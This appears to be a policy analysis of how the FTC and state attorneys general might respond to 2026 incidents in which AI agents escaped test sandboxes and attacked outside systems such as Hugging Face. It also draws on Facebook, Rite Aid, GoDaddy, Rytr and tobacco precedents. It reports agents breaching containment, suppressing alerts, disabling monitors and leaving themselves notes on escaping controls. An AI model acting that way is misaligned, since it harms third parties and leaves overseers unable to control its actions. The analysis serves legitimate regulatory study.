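A 2012 FTC order barred Facebook, now Meta, from misleading users about privacy. The FTC (2019) alleged that the company kept sharing the data of users' friends with outside apps, even when those friends had chosen stricter settings. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) imposed a $5 billion penalty under the part of the FTC Act that punishes breaches of earlier orders.

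The order also requires Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launching it, and to write a longer report when the risks are serious. If an outside app misuses the data of 500 or more users, Facebook must report it within 30 days. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify every quarter that the company is complying, and could face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. An outside assessor examines the privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

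Under the FTC's order, Facebook must require developers of apps that use its data to certify each year that they follow its rules, and must cut off those that don't. This made Facebook responsible for policing businesses that depended on it, although the measure was meant to restrain Facebook. An order requiring a frontier lab to police its deployers would give the lab a lawful reason to refuse service to a customer that was also a competitor.

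The penalty did not visibly weaken Facebook. It came to 9 per cent of the company's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, and MPR News (2019) predicted that it would have little effect on the company. Facebook's shares rose by almost 2 per cent on 12 July 2019, when news broke that the FTC had approved the settlement. Investors had known since April that the penalty might reach $5 billion, so the rise probably reflected relief that the order left the advertising business largely intact. Revenue grew to about $71 billion in 2019 and $86 billion in 2020.

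These figures suggest that a large company with loyal users can absorb a record penalty and two decades of supervision, though Facebook might have grown even faster without the order. The FTC later proposed findings that Facebook had breached the new order too, by misdescribing a feature that was supposed to cut off apps' access to data after 90 days.

### Rite Aid's ban on facial recognition

Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain, used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers as a result. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and had breached a 2010 order on data security.

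The FTC's *Decision and Order* for Rite Aid banned the company from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. The company had 45 days to delete the photos and videos it had used, along with any models or algorithms derived even partly from them. It also had to tell other companies that had received this material to delete it.

Rite Aid may use other systems that identify people by their bodies or behaviour only if it tests them beforehand, and every year afterwards, under conditions close to those in its stores. It must also have reliable scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate. It must stop using a system that creates a risk of substantial harm if the company cannot promptly eliminate that risk. These clauses are the closest precedent for an FTC order that sets conditions on releasing an AI agent.

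Rite Aid's later history provides little evidence about the order's effect on competition. Fortune (2023) reported that the company had filed for bankruptcy two months before the order, partly because of claims over opioid prescriptions. It filed again in 2025 and closed its remaining stores that year. The ban can hardly have contributed much, because the FTC said Rite Aid had stopped using the technology in 2020. Rite Aid could also lose facial recognition and keep its main business of selling medicines, whereas a similar ban on an AI lab could remove its main product.

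### GoDaddy's security programme

GoDaddy, a web hosting company, is a closer parallel to OpenAI because its case involved poor security and no earlier FTC order. GoDaddy advertised "award-winning security", but according to the FTC, it did not monitor for threats or require a second proof of identity at login, and intruders got into customers' websites several times. The FTC, under Chairman Ferguson, approved the final order 3-0 in 2025.

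The FTC's *Decision and Order* for GoDaddy forbids false claims about security and sets detailed requirements for a security programme. GoDaddy must keep logs, analyse events almost as they happen, scan its network for weaknesses every day and have testers try to break in at least once a year. If it buys another web host, it must test that company's safeguards and fix serious problems before connecting the two networks.

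An independent assessor reviews the programme after the first year and then every two years. The FTC can reject GoDaddy's choice of assessor, and GoDaddy cannot use trade secrecy to withhold documents the assessor has seen. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, according to the FTC.

GoDaddy paid no penalty. It told the press that it had already implemented some of the requirements and expected "minimal financial impact", according to PYMNTS's *GoDaddy to Settle FTC Charges of ‘Unreasonable Security Practices’*. Companies have an incentive to reassure investors, but the claim is plausible because the FTC's complaint was that GoDaddy lacked standard tools. An AI lab might find a similar order more expensive because there is no settled standard for containing agents.

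### Rytr and Ferguson's dissent

Rytr sold subscriptions to more than 40 AI writing tools, one of which drafted customer reviews. The FTC alleged in 2024 that offering this tool was unfair and gave businesses the means to deceive shoppers. Rytr settled by agreeing never to offer a service for generating reviews. The order took effect in December 2024, and the FTC set it aside about a year later.

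Rytr probably lost little revenue from the ban, because it had already withdrawn the review tool by the time the FTC announced the case, and each subscription covered all the other tools. Rytr does not publish sales figures that could confirm this.

The Rytr case matters more for its dissent. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) accepted that a company can violate Section 5 by giving others the means to deceive. The idea comes from a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that sold falsely labelled wool clothing to shops. But he argued that courts had traditionally applied it to sellers of misleading marketing material, and to products that were deceptive in themselves or had no purpose except breaking the law. In his view, Rytr's tool fitted neither description, because an honest customer could use it to draft an honest review.

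Ferguson wrote that, under the FTC's reasoning, makers of pencils or word processors would break the law whenever somebody might use their products to lie. He compared Rytr to the makers of video recorders, whom the Supreme Court protected in 1984 because people could use the machines lawfully as well as to copy films illegally.

Ferguson thought that a company selling a product with lawful uses is still liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to break Section 5. His example was a clockmaker that licensed its famous name to another firm, knew that the firm was using it to deceive buyers, and did nothing. The Rytr complaint, by contrast, did not identify any published fake reviews.

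He also thought the case was bad policy. He argued that generative AI was too new for aggressive regulation and that Congress had not given the FTC the power to regulate AI. In his view, the agency should apply its ordinary law to AI companies without stretching it to cover them. He added that punishing a company for a tool that helps people write threatened free speech.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* adopted most of Ferguson's argument. It also rejected the unfairness charge because the complaint lacked adequate evidence of injury and ignored the tool's benefits. The FTC acted partly on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which directed it to review past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC will have to overcome the same objection to any new order against an AI lab.

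### Does the Rytr reasoning protect AI labs?

The dissent in the Rytr case offers OpenAI little protection over the Hugging Face breach. No customer was involved in the breach, so the FTC would not need to argue that OpenAI gave someone else the means to break the law. The breach also actually happened, whereas the fake reviews in the Rytr case were hypothetical.

The reasoning helps a lab more when a customer's agent causes the damage. If a criminal tells a general-purpose agent to break into a bank, the case looks much like Rytr, and the FTC would have to show that the lab knew or should have known about the criminal's plan.

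Ferguson's test is harder to apply when an innocent customer assigns an ordinary task and the agent breaks into another company to complete it. The labs now know that their agents sometimes do this, and the FTC could argue that this gives them reason to expect it. A lab would answer that the test concerns what a particular customer will do, and that general awareness of rare failures is not enough. The lab's reading of Ferguson's dissent is probably the better one. But the FTC could avoid the issue by charging the lab with its own failure to build adequate safeguards.

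A deception case would be the easiest for the FTC to bring. It could challenge an AI lab's safety claims without a new legal theory. Ferguson supported the settlement with DoNotPay, a company accused of exaggerating what its AI service could do, on the same day he dissented in Rytr. He also voted for the GoDaddy order, which was based on the company's claims about its security.

The policy half of the dissent may do more to restrict the remedy than to prevent a case. An order to secure test environments would apply familiar law to a new kind of software, but an order on how OpenAI must train its models would look much more like the AI regulation that Ferguson said Congress had not authorised.

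### Four orders the FTC could seek

The following orders are inferences from the Facebook, Rite Aid and GoDaddy cases. No agency has proposed them. The FTC could combine several in one settlement.

A security programme is the most likely remedy, since GoDaddy's could serve as a model. A lab might have to keep an inventory of running agents, record what they do and check every route out of a sandbox before a test. It would also need someone with authority to stop the test after an alert. The GoDaddy order requires the company to design its safeguards on the assumption that intrusion is highly likely, and the equivalent for a lab would be to assume that its agents will try to get out of the sandbox.

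Much of this would formalise what OpenAI says it already does. The main difference is that switching off a monitor, as OpenAI did in July, could then lead to penalties. The programme could also affect testing vendors. GoDaddy has to write security requirements into its contracts with suppliers, and a similar clause for Anthropic would pass obligations on to Irregular.

**Limits on safety claims** would require less engineering but more careful records. Before advertising that an agent asks permission for risky actions, the lab would need test results showing how often it does. The lab would have to recheck those results whenever it replaced the model, because the claim might no longer be true. But a lab could also comply by saying less. The GoDaddy order forbids false statements about security but does not require the company to tell customers everything it knows, and vague advertising would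 make it harder for customers to compare agents.

**Deleting a model** would be the harshest remedy and probably the least likely. Rite Aid had to delete models because it built them with images that the FTC said it had used unfairly. In the Hugging Face case, the harm came from how the model behaved, so the precedent fits only if OpenAI trained a model on data its agents took, and there is no public evidence that it did.

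If the FTC did require deletion, an order with the words "derived in whole or in part" could extend to several generations of products, because labs often use one model to produce training data for the next. Engineers would have to keep records of what went into each model to know which ones to delete. Deleting an open-weight model would achieve little once thousands of people had downloaded copies.

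**Conditions on release** could draw on Facebook's reviews before each launch and Rite Aid's duty to test before use. A lab would have to show in realistic tests that an agent was unlikely to exceed its limits, and withdraw the agent if new evidence suggested otherwise.

Producing that evidence would be harder than measuring errors in facial recognition, because serious failures of agents are rare. Irregular put its incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Suppose an agent breaks out at exactly that rate. The chance of seeing no breakout in *n* independent runs is

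(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ,

which falls to 5 per cent at about 30,000 runs. A lab that wanted to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was lower would therefore need about 30,000 runs without a single breakout. Anthropic had more than 141,000 test runs to search after the July incident, so a large lab could manage this, but a small one might struggle to pay for it with every new model.

Realistic tests also conflict with the security programme. An agent that will use the internet once deployed should ideally have internet access during the test, but a secure sandbox prevents this. A lab could build a convincing imitation of the internet, but Anthropic's replays suggest that models act differently depending on how real their surroundings seem. The FTC would have to either let the lab make its tests less realistic or accept some risk to outsiders.

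### Who else would have to comply

An FTC order binds only the company that signed it or lost the case, along with its subsidiaries and successors, because competitors had no chance to answer the allegations behind it. Competitors would gain most from conditions on release, which could delay the named lab's product. A security programme would take some of the lab's money and engineers, but customers might hardly notice. Limits on claims would be a smaller disadvantage, because Section 5 also forbids rivals to deceive customers. But the named lab would risk a penalty for its first new false claim, while a rival could usually expect only an order.

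None of the four earlier cases shows a competitor winning customers because of an FTC order. Facebook kept growing, and GoDaddy expected to pay little. But neither company sold a product that falls behind as quickly as an AI model, so these cases may understate how much a delay would hurt a frontier lab. A 20-year order is also long for an industry where a model can become outdated within months. A lab under such an order might still be following a testing procedure written for its 2026 agents long after rivals had found a better one, unless it persuaded the FTC to change the order.

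The FTC has several ways to extend one order's requirements to the rest of the industry. For example, if it wins a fully litigated administrative case, it can send its decision to other companies. Any company that then knowingly engages in the same practice can face civil penalties, even for a first violation. A consent order does not give the FTC this power, so a lab that settles may bear the new duties alone. Its rivals would generally prefer a quick settlement, because they may come under similar pressure if the lab fights and loses.

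The FTC could also write a rule for all labs. It would need reason to believe that the harmful practice was prevalent, and would have to hold hearings with limited cross-examination of witnesses by interested parties. Incidents at several labs would help show that the practice was prevalent. But this kind of rulemaking is slow, and a rule on agents would be hard to reconcile with Ferguson's view that Congress has not asked the FTC to regulate AI.

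In the most common and less formal method, the FTC repeats similar terms in one settlement after another, and lawyers start advising other clients to meet them. The Facebook and GoDaddy orders, six years apart, have nearly the same provisions for outside assessments. A lab that read an order against OpenAI might copy the security programme in it, hoping to avoid being investigated itself.

Ferguson and Holyoak, who might have used this method on AI, have criticised it. When both were commissioners, Ferguson joined a dissent in which Holyoak pointed out that the FTC had asserted another new legal theory only in consent orders, where no court would examine it. The objection is fair, because a company may accept a doubtful theory to end an expensive investigation. If Ferguson still agrees, he has reason to keep an order against one lab focused on its particular failures, or to negotiate separate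 orders with several labs at the same time. If those orders were similar, they would remove much of the advantage that rivals gain when only one lab has to comply.

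## State lawsuits and investigations after the incidents

The FTC would struggle to get a fine from OpenAI for a first violation, but state attorneys general can usually ask for one. Nearly every state has a consumer protection law that resembles Section 5, and most of these laws let a court impose a civil penalty the first time a company breaks them. The ruling in *AMG* does not limit these powers, since it interpreted a federal statute. Some states set a higher bar, such as Florida, which reserves penalties for companies that knew or should have known that their conduct was unfair or deceptive.

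California's especially broad Unfair Competition Law covers any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, so the attorney general can also use it against a company that breaks another law. For a deception claim, the state only has to prove that the company was likely to mislead the public. It doesn't have to show that anyone lost money, which is the hardest thing for the FTC to prove about the Hugging Face breach. An unfairness claim is less certain, because California's courts have used several tests and one resembles the FTC's test.

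Civil penalties go to the government, so a state can punish a lab without compensating the company its agents attacked. The states had prepared for AI cases well before the breach. According to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, the National Association of Attorneys General published an analysis in February 2025 of how existing laws apply to AI products. The association identified consumer protection, children's privacy and data protection laws as the main tools.

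### The first investigations

On 3 August 2026, 15 Republican attorneys general warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve evidence about the breach, according to *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026). *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wanted all of OpenAI's records, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. A preservation request is not a lawsuit and seeks no payment, but a court can punish a company that destroys evidence after receiving one. The records of more than a thousand agents are easy to lose unless someone decides to keep them.

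Alabama went further on 24 August, when Attorney General Steve Marshall opened an investigation of both OpenAI and Altman. His office called the incident a "massive" data breach in its announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Priest, 2026). The word fits the number of agents better than the amount of data, since Hugging Face reported that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets. Alabama does not appear to have sued.

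California announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office said it was also monitoring whether the rest of the AI industry complied with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

### The October lawsuits over ChatGPT

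On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. The suits mainly concern the safety of the ChatGPT chatbot, although news reports often mention them alongside the breach. The states allege that OpenAI told parents and other customers that ChatGPT was safe even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. They also object to how the company collected children's data.

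The states coordinated their work and used the same outside lawyers, but each filed in its own courts (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite rogue agents as further evidence that OpenAI's products are unsafe. Only Iowa brought a separate claim over how the company tests autonomous agents.

The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That restriction could affect competition more than any fine. Researchers have no agreed way to demonstrate alignment, so a strict judge could turn the restriction into a ban with no clear end. It would apply only to OpenAI, so rivals could keep using their models to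 build better ones.

OpenAI already faced similar claims about its chatbot. Florida sued in June, before the breach, and named Altman personally. It sought up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Later that month, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states about advertising, health data and the treatment of minors, as reported in eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The Florida case and the eight October cases are at an early stage, and the nine state courts could reach different conclusions about similar conduct.

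### California's lawsuit over the breach

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, in a case entirely about rogue agents. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it kept the tests under strict control.

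The deception claim looks like the stronger part of the case. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for continuous monitoring that the company did not put in place. OpenAI has admitted that its automated monitors were not running during the test. The state must still show that OpenAI's public statements were misleading when it made them, which a breach of its own policy would not prove by itself.

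The state also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which California law defines as an unreasonable interference with a community's health, safety or comfort. The usual example is a polluting factory. Bonta says the danger continues, though OpenAI could argue that the attack ended in July and that it has since repaired its defences. He cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

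Bonta also relies on OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each case was, because a brief visit to a forbidden website and an attack on a hospital could both count as a loss of control. California alleges that OpenAI refused to provide those details and answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

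California wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it operates, pay penalties and give up profits from the alleged violations. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the state also seeks damages, but the title of the complaint does not mention them. The profits could be far larger than the penalties if a judge linked the unsafe tests to sales of the finished models. That link would be hard to prove because OpenAI earned nothing directly from ExploitGym.

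California Attorney General Bonta's office argued in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. That argument applies more to an internal test than to agents that customers control, and the complaint is mainly about testing.

### Why OpenAI and not Anthropic?

OpenAI complained that California had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. By early December 2026, no state appears to have announced that it was suing, subpoenaing or investigating Anthropic over its agents. States sometimes investigate in private, so Anthropic could still be under investigation.

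Bonta could bring a similar case against Anthropic, which also has its headquarters in San Francisco and whose models also entered other organisations' systems. But the facts are less favourable to him, because Irregular built the test environment that leaked and Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records. OpenAI's attack involved hundreds of agents and came after several warnings, so a prosecutor with limited staff could reasonably start with OpenAI.

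The difference still affects competition. While the case lasts, OpenAI has to pay its lawyers, hand over internal documents and explain the lawsuit to customers. Its rivals can read the filings and fix the same weaknesses before anyone sues them. OpenAI also had obligations to California before the breach, because Bonta had obtained a commitment to prioritise safety when the company reorganised, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Google and Meta gave no such commitment because they had no nonprofit to reorganise.

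### What counts as one violation?

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the most the statute allows. The statute does not define a violation, so a judge has to decide what counts as one. The judge could start from the figures in the complaint, which Headwaters Wire reported as more than 80 losses of control, about 700 attacking agents, and roughly 17,600 actions during the attack. For a deception claim, the judge could instead count the users OpenAI misled.

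The table applies the maximum penalty to two hypothetical labs, one with $20 billion in yearly revenue and one with $100 million. It assumes a single defendant and an invented figure of one million users.

| What the judge counts | Violations | Total penalty | Per cent of large lab's revenue | Per cent of small lab's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of control | 80 | $200,000 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
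| Attacking agents | 700 | $1.75 million | 0.009 | 1.75 |
| Actions during the attack | 17,600 | $44 million | 0.22 | 44 |
| Misled users | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | 12.5 | 2,500 |

The largest penalty is 12,500 times the smallest, although the statute and the amount per violation are the same. If both OpenAI defendants were liable, every total would double. Florida's maximum of $10,000 per violation would quadruple the totals.

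Most of these penalties would have little effect on a large lab. The small lab could survive a penalty based on the number of agents but might not survive one based on their actions. A start-up can rent enough computers to run hundreds of agents, so the number of actions is a poor measure of how much it can afford to pay. The number of misled users is fairer in this respect, because a small lab usually has fewer of them. If the small lab had 5,000 users and the large lab had a million, the small lab would owe $12.5 million, and each lab would lose 12.5 per cent of its revenue.

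California courts have accepted very large numbers of violations in deception cases. In a case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a trial judge found about 275,000 violations, mostly by counting individual marketing materials and communications, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each. An appeals court reduced the total from $344 million to $302 million in 2022. This suggests that OpenAI's greatest financial risk comes from what it told the public. A judge would have less reason to count each of the 17,600 actions as a separate violation, because they were steps in one attack.

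The judge can also consider a company's assets and net worth, and would be unlikely to take 44 per cent of a start-up's revenue for a single incident. That discretion protects small labs from the worst results in the table, but they still face legal costs and investors who worry about the maximum penalty.

### A lawsuit to stop the leading labs

On 12 November, four days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, which includes xAI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

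Private plaintiffs have a harder task than Bonta because the Unfair Competition Law requires them to show that they lost money or property, although an organisation can sometimes rely on what it spent responding to the defendant's conduct. They also cannot collect civil penalties. A judge would have to decide which models count as the most advanced, and California's courts may refuse to issue an order under this law if it would make them regulators of a complex industry. The nonprofits seem unlikely to get everything they want, but a narrower order is possible.

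If they did succeed, the five companies could presumably keep selling their existing models. They would save the cost of training new ones, and none would have to worry that another might release something better. An order that froze each company at its present level would preserve the leader's advantage. If the judge instead limited all five to the level of today's best model, the companies that were behind could catch up. The five companies' products would become more alike, and they would have to compete harder on price.

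Developers outside the lawsuit would gain in either case. Z.ai, whose open-weight model Hugging Face used to investigate the breach, could keep improving its models, and a San Francisco judge would have difficulty enforcing an order against it. American start-ups could also keep developing models, though few can afford the chips for a frontier model. The five companies might keep most of their market power for a year or two and then lose it to competitors that the order did not cover. The nonprofits would also have failed to stop the technology they consider dangerous.

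### Would one state's order set national practice?

An injunction from California would bind only OpenAI, but probably everywhere the company operates. OpenAI does not train separate models for different states, so an order to monitor every test would change how it develops models for all its customers. Orders about the finished product are easier to confine to one state. For example, a company can use customers' locations to apply Florida's rules on children's data only in Florida, although it may find a single national rule cheaper.

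A trial court's decision does not bind other judges in California, but a published appeals court decision would guide later cases against other labs. Rivals might still adopt the injunction's requirements, and they would have more reason to if it specified what OpenAI had to install and how to test it, rather than only requiring the company to be careful.

A settlement with many states could have a wider reach. The Innovation Attorney described the usual method, in which one attorney general leads the investigation, serves a single subpoena and shares the evidence with the other states. States have negotiated nationwide deals this way since the tobacco settlement of 1998. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta settled in August 2026 with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Without admitting wrongdoing,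 it agreed to limit teenagers' use of its apps and pay up to $17.1 billion.

Under an unusual condition of the settlement, Meta pays the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims*. The states therefore have a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors, and Meta pays less if those competitors avoid the restrictions.

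OpenAI has already complained of unequal treatment, so it might well ask for a similar condition covering Anthropic and Google, though no attorney general has proposed one. Such a condition would reduce the disadvantage of settling first. But if it also covered smaller labs, they would face pressure to accept terms that OpenAI had negotiated to suit itself. For example, a daily report on every agent might take OpenAI little effort but occupy a start-up's whole security team.

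### The federal effort to override state AI laws

The Trump administration wants fewer state restrictions on AI. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and by the spring the department and xAI were fighting Colorado's AI law, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). A president cannot repeal state laws by order, but Congress can override them, and courts can strike down those that conflict with federal law or the Constitution.

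California's case against OpenAI is harder to challenge than Colorado's law because the Unfair Competition Law applies to every business. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, has long argued that no law has an exemption for AI. Such an exemption would be awkward for the administration to defend because it has said that lawsuits can keep AI safe without new rules, and state consumer protection cases are that kind of lawsuit.

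Congress could still limit these state actions. In June, the White House and Congress were discussing a deal to override some state AI laws in return for support on children's online safety, but they had not agreed on a text, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). In November, a broad AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic support was still before Congress, Barmann reported.

How any such bill would affect OpenAI's case depends on the bill's wording. If Congress overrode only laws specific to AI, Bonta's suit could continue unchanged. If it barred states from regulating how companies develop and test models, OpenAI could argue that a judge may no longer order changes to its tests, even under a general law. California might then keep its claim for penalties over misleading statements but lose the injunction. OpenAI would avoid the remedy most likely to slow it down, and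 its rivals would lose an advantage they now have.

Officials in both parties oppose a broad override. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to block state AI laws and defended their power to use existing ones, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Republican officials also sent the first warning to OpenAI after the breach and brought most of the October lawsuits. Congress will probably find it easier to override a few AI laws than to take away a power attorneys general use against every industry. That could change if a state judge stopped a leading American lab from training new models, because federal officials could then argue that one state was deciding how the whole country competes in AI.

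## The 1998 tobacco settlement and the market shares it protected

State attorneys general have already reshaped one national industry through a settlement. In November 1998, 46 states settled with the four largest US cigarette makers: Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. The states wanted to recover their spending on sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, the companies accepted limits on advertising and promised the states $206 billion over 25 years.

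Viscusi and Hersch noted in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (2010) that the tobacco companies had not lost any of the state cases. The companies may have agreed to pay so much partly because they could pass most of the cost on to smokers, and other terms limited the sales they would lose to companies that had not signed.

### Payments tied to future sales

The four cigarette makers agreed to yearly payments that depended on current sales. Each paid according to its share of their combined shipments, and the total fell when Americans bought fewer cigarettes. The payments continue forever and rise by at least 3 per cent a year, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement*. A fixed sum for past harm would have given the companies no new reason to raise prices, because they would have owed the same amount however much they sold.

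The settlement worked like a tax on each pack of cigarettes. Jeremy Bulow, who directed the FTC's Bureau of Economics, put it at about 35 cents in a speech to antitrust lawyers. He objected that such a deal raises every company's cost of selling one more pack by the same amount, so they all raise prices together. Bulow was speaking for himself, not the agency.

Companies outside the agreement could still undercut the four. The agreement, whose text R.J. Reynolds publishes, therefore reduces the payments if the participating companies lose market share. Each percentage point lost beyond the first two cuts the payments by 3 per cent, provided that economic consultants find the agreement contributed significantly to the loss. If the participants' share fell from 99 to 92 per cent, five points would count and the payments would fall by 15 per cent, which would have been $1.35 billion of the $9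 billion due in 2009.

A state could avoid its part of the cut by passing and enforcing an escrow law, which required companies outside the settlement to set money aside for every cigarette they sold. States without such a law would absorb the cut instead. Lawmakers heard at a hearing of the North Dakota Legislature (1999) that their state's payments could fall to zero without one. Every state in the settlement passed an escrow law.

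The escrow laws required a cigarette maker outside the agreement to either join it or deposit money in escrow. The deposit started at about 19 cents a pack in 1999 and rose to 38 cents by 2007, before adjusting for inflation. The money would pay any judgment or settlement over harm caused by the company's cigarettes. The company collected the interest and got back whatever remained after 25 years.

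Small companies that joined the settlement within about 90 days paid nothing on sales up to their 1998 market share or 125 per cent of their 1997 share, whichever was greater. The White House's Domestic Policy Council valued this exemption at 45 cents a pack. Bulow thought it would weaken competition even though it helped small companies, because the big four could expect those companies to grow to the limit and then stop. The four would therefore lose fewer customers if they raised prices.

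Liggett, the fifth-largest cigarette maker, threatened to stay out of the settlement and sell at low prices. According to Bulow, Philip Morris then paid it $300 million for three declining brands with yearly sales of $40 million, and Liggett signed.

### An outsider's price advantage per pack

In 2007 the large companies paid about 53 cents a pack, and the escrow laws required outsiders to deposit about 50 cents, according to figures Judge Reena Raggi cited in *Freedom Holdings, Inc. v. Cuomo* (2010). The table adds an invented cost of $1 for making and selling each pack.

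| Cents per pack | Large company | Outsider without an escrow law | Outsider with an escrow law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and selling | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Payment or deposit | 53 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 153 | 100 | 150 |
| Outsider's advantage | | 53 | 3 |

The table overstates the burden on the outsider, because deposits may be refunded. If the escrow fund earns 4 per cent a year and the outsider's investors expect 15 per cent, the interest and eventual refund are worth about 14 cents today. The deposit's net cost is therefore 36 cents, and the outsider keeps an advantage of 17 cents. An outsider that could raise money at 4 per cent would lose nothing on the deposit, so the escrow laws were hardest on young companies with expensive financing. Taxes could add to the burden, because an outsider could deduct its deposits only if it gave up the interest and the refund.

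For the first few years, outsiders could also avoid most of the cost by selling in only one state. The original laws refunded any deposit above the state's share of what the outsider would have paid under the national agreement. New York's share was 12.76 per cent, so an outsider that sold only there could recover 87 per cent of its deposits. States began closing this loophole in 2003.

### Prices rose by more than the payments

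The four companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack immediately after signing. From 1997 to the end of 2002, the average price rose by more than a dollar a pack, excluding state and federal tax increases, while the settlement payments came to 44 cents a pack. *Public Policy and Market Competition* (Ciliberto and Kuminoff, 2010) investigated whether the agreement had helped the companies end a price war that began in 1993.

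Researchers studied sales of 291 cigarette products at five supermarkets in Knoxville, Tennessee, and estimated how smokers responded to prices. They then calculated what companies would have charged if they had competed or colluded. For 2002, the model of collusion with long-term planning predicted a median price of $2.67, compared with the actual $2.66. The comparable model of competition predicted $3.19. Collusion can lead to a lower price because companies acting together share the future profits from addicted customers, which gives them more reason to keep cigarettes affordable.

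The result depends heavily on the estimated cost of producing a pack. Ciliberto and Kuminoff based their main estimate on the lowest prices from the price war. When they used lower figures from the companies' accounts, the model of competition also predicted $2.67. The study is therefore good evidence that pricing changed after the settlement, but it cannot show that the companies colluded. It also covers only one city.

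The states wanted people to smoke less, and higher cigarette prices helped. Snyder (2007) estimates that smoking fell by 4 per cent as a direct result of the agreement. Higher prices for AI agents would lack this benefit, because regulators want agents to be safer, but few want businesses to use fewer of them.

### The large companies still lost customers

The four original companies' share of sales fell from 97.1 per cent in 1997 to 85.9 per cent in 2007. The share held by companies outside the agreement rose from 0.4 per cent to a peak of 8.1 per cent in 2003, then slipped to 5.4 per cent by 2007. Companies that joined the agreement later held the rest, which grew from about 2.5 to 8.7 per cent.

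Outsiders grew quickly while the loophole was open, and they did not disappear after the states closed it. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest criticism of the settlement. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the settlement had turned a competitive industry into a cartel and preserved the tobacco giants' share of more than 96 per cent. Bulow had expected the escrow laws to drive outsiders out of business.

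The settlement probably protected the large companies from bigger losses. An outsider with the full 53-cent advantage could have taken many more customers, and the outsiders' share fell once the loophole began to close. But part of that fall occurred because the largest outsider, General Tobacco, joined the agreement in 2004 and no longer counted as an outsider.

Concentration hardly changed. Viscusi and Hersch calculated an HHI of 3,327 in 1998 and 3,336 in 2005. The 2004 merger between R.J. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson offset the effect of smaller companies' growth on the index. If the two had been one company all along, the index would have fallen from 4,066 in 1997 to 3,336 in 2005. The HHI alone would be a poor way to judge an AI settlement, because in the tobacco case it showed neither the growth of small companies nor the jump in prices.

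Some economists also feared that the advertising limits would freeze market shares, since a new brand needs to attract attention. Viscusi and Hersch found that the worst of these fears did not come true. The companies put more of their marketing money into discounts, which rose from $3.4 billion in 1998 to $10.6 billion in 2005. Some price competition therefore survived, although the discounts applied to much higher prices.

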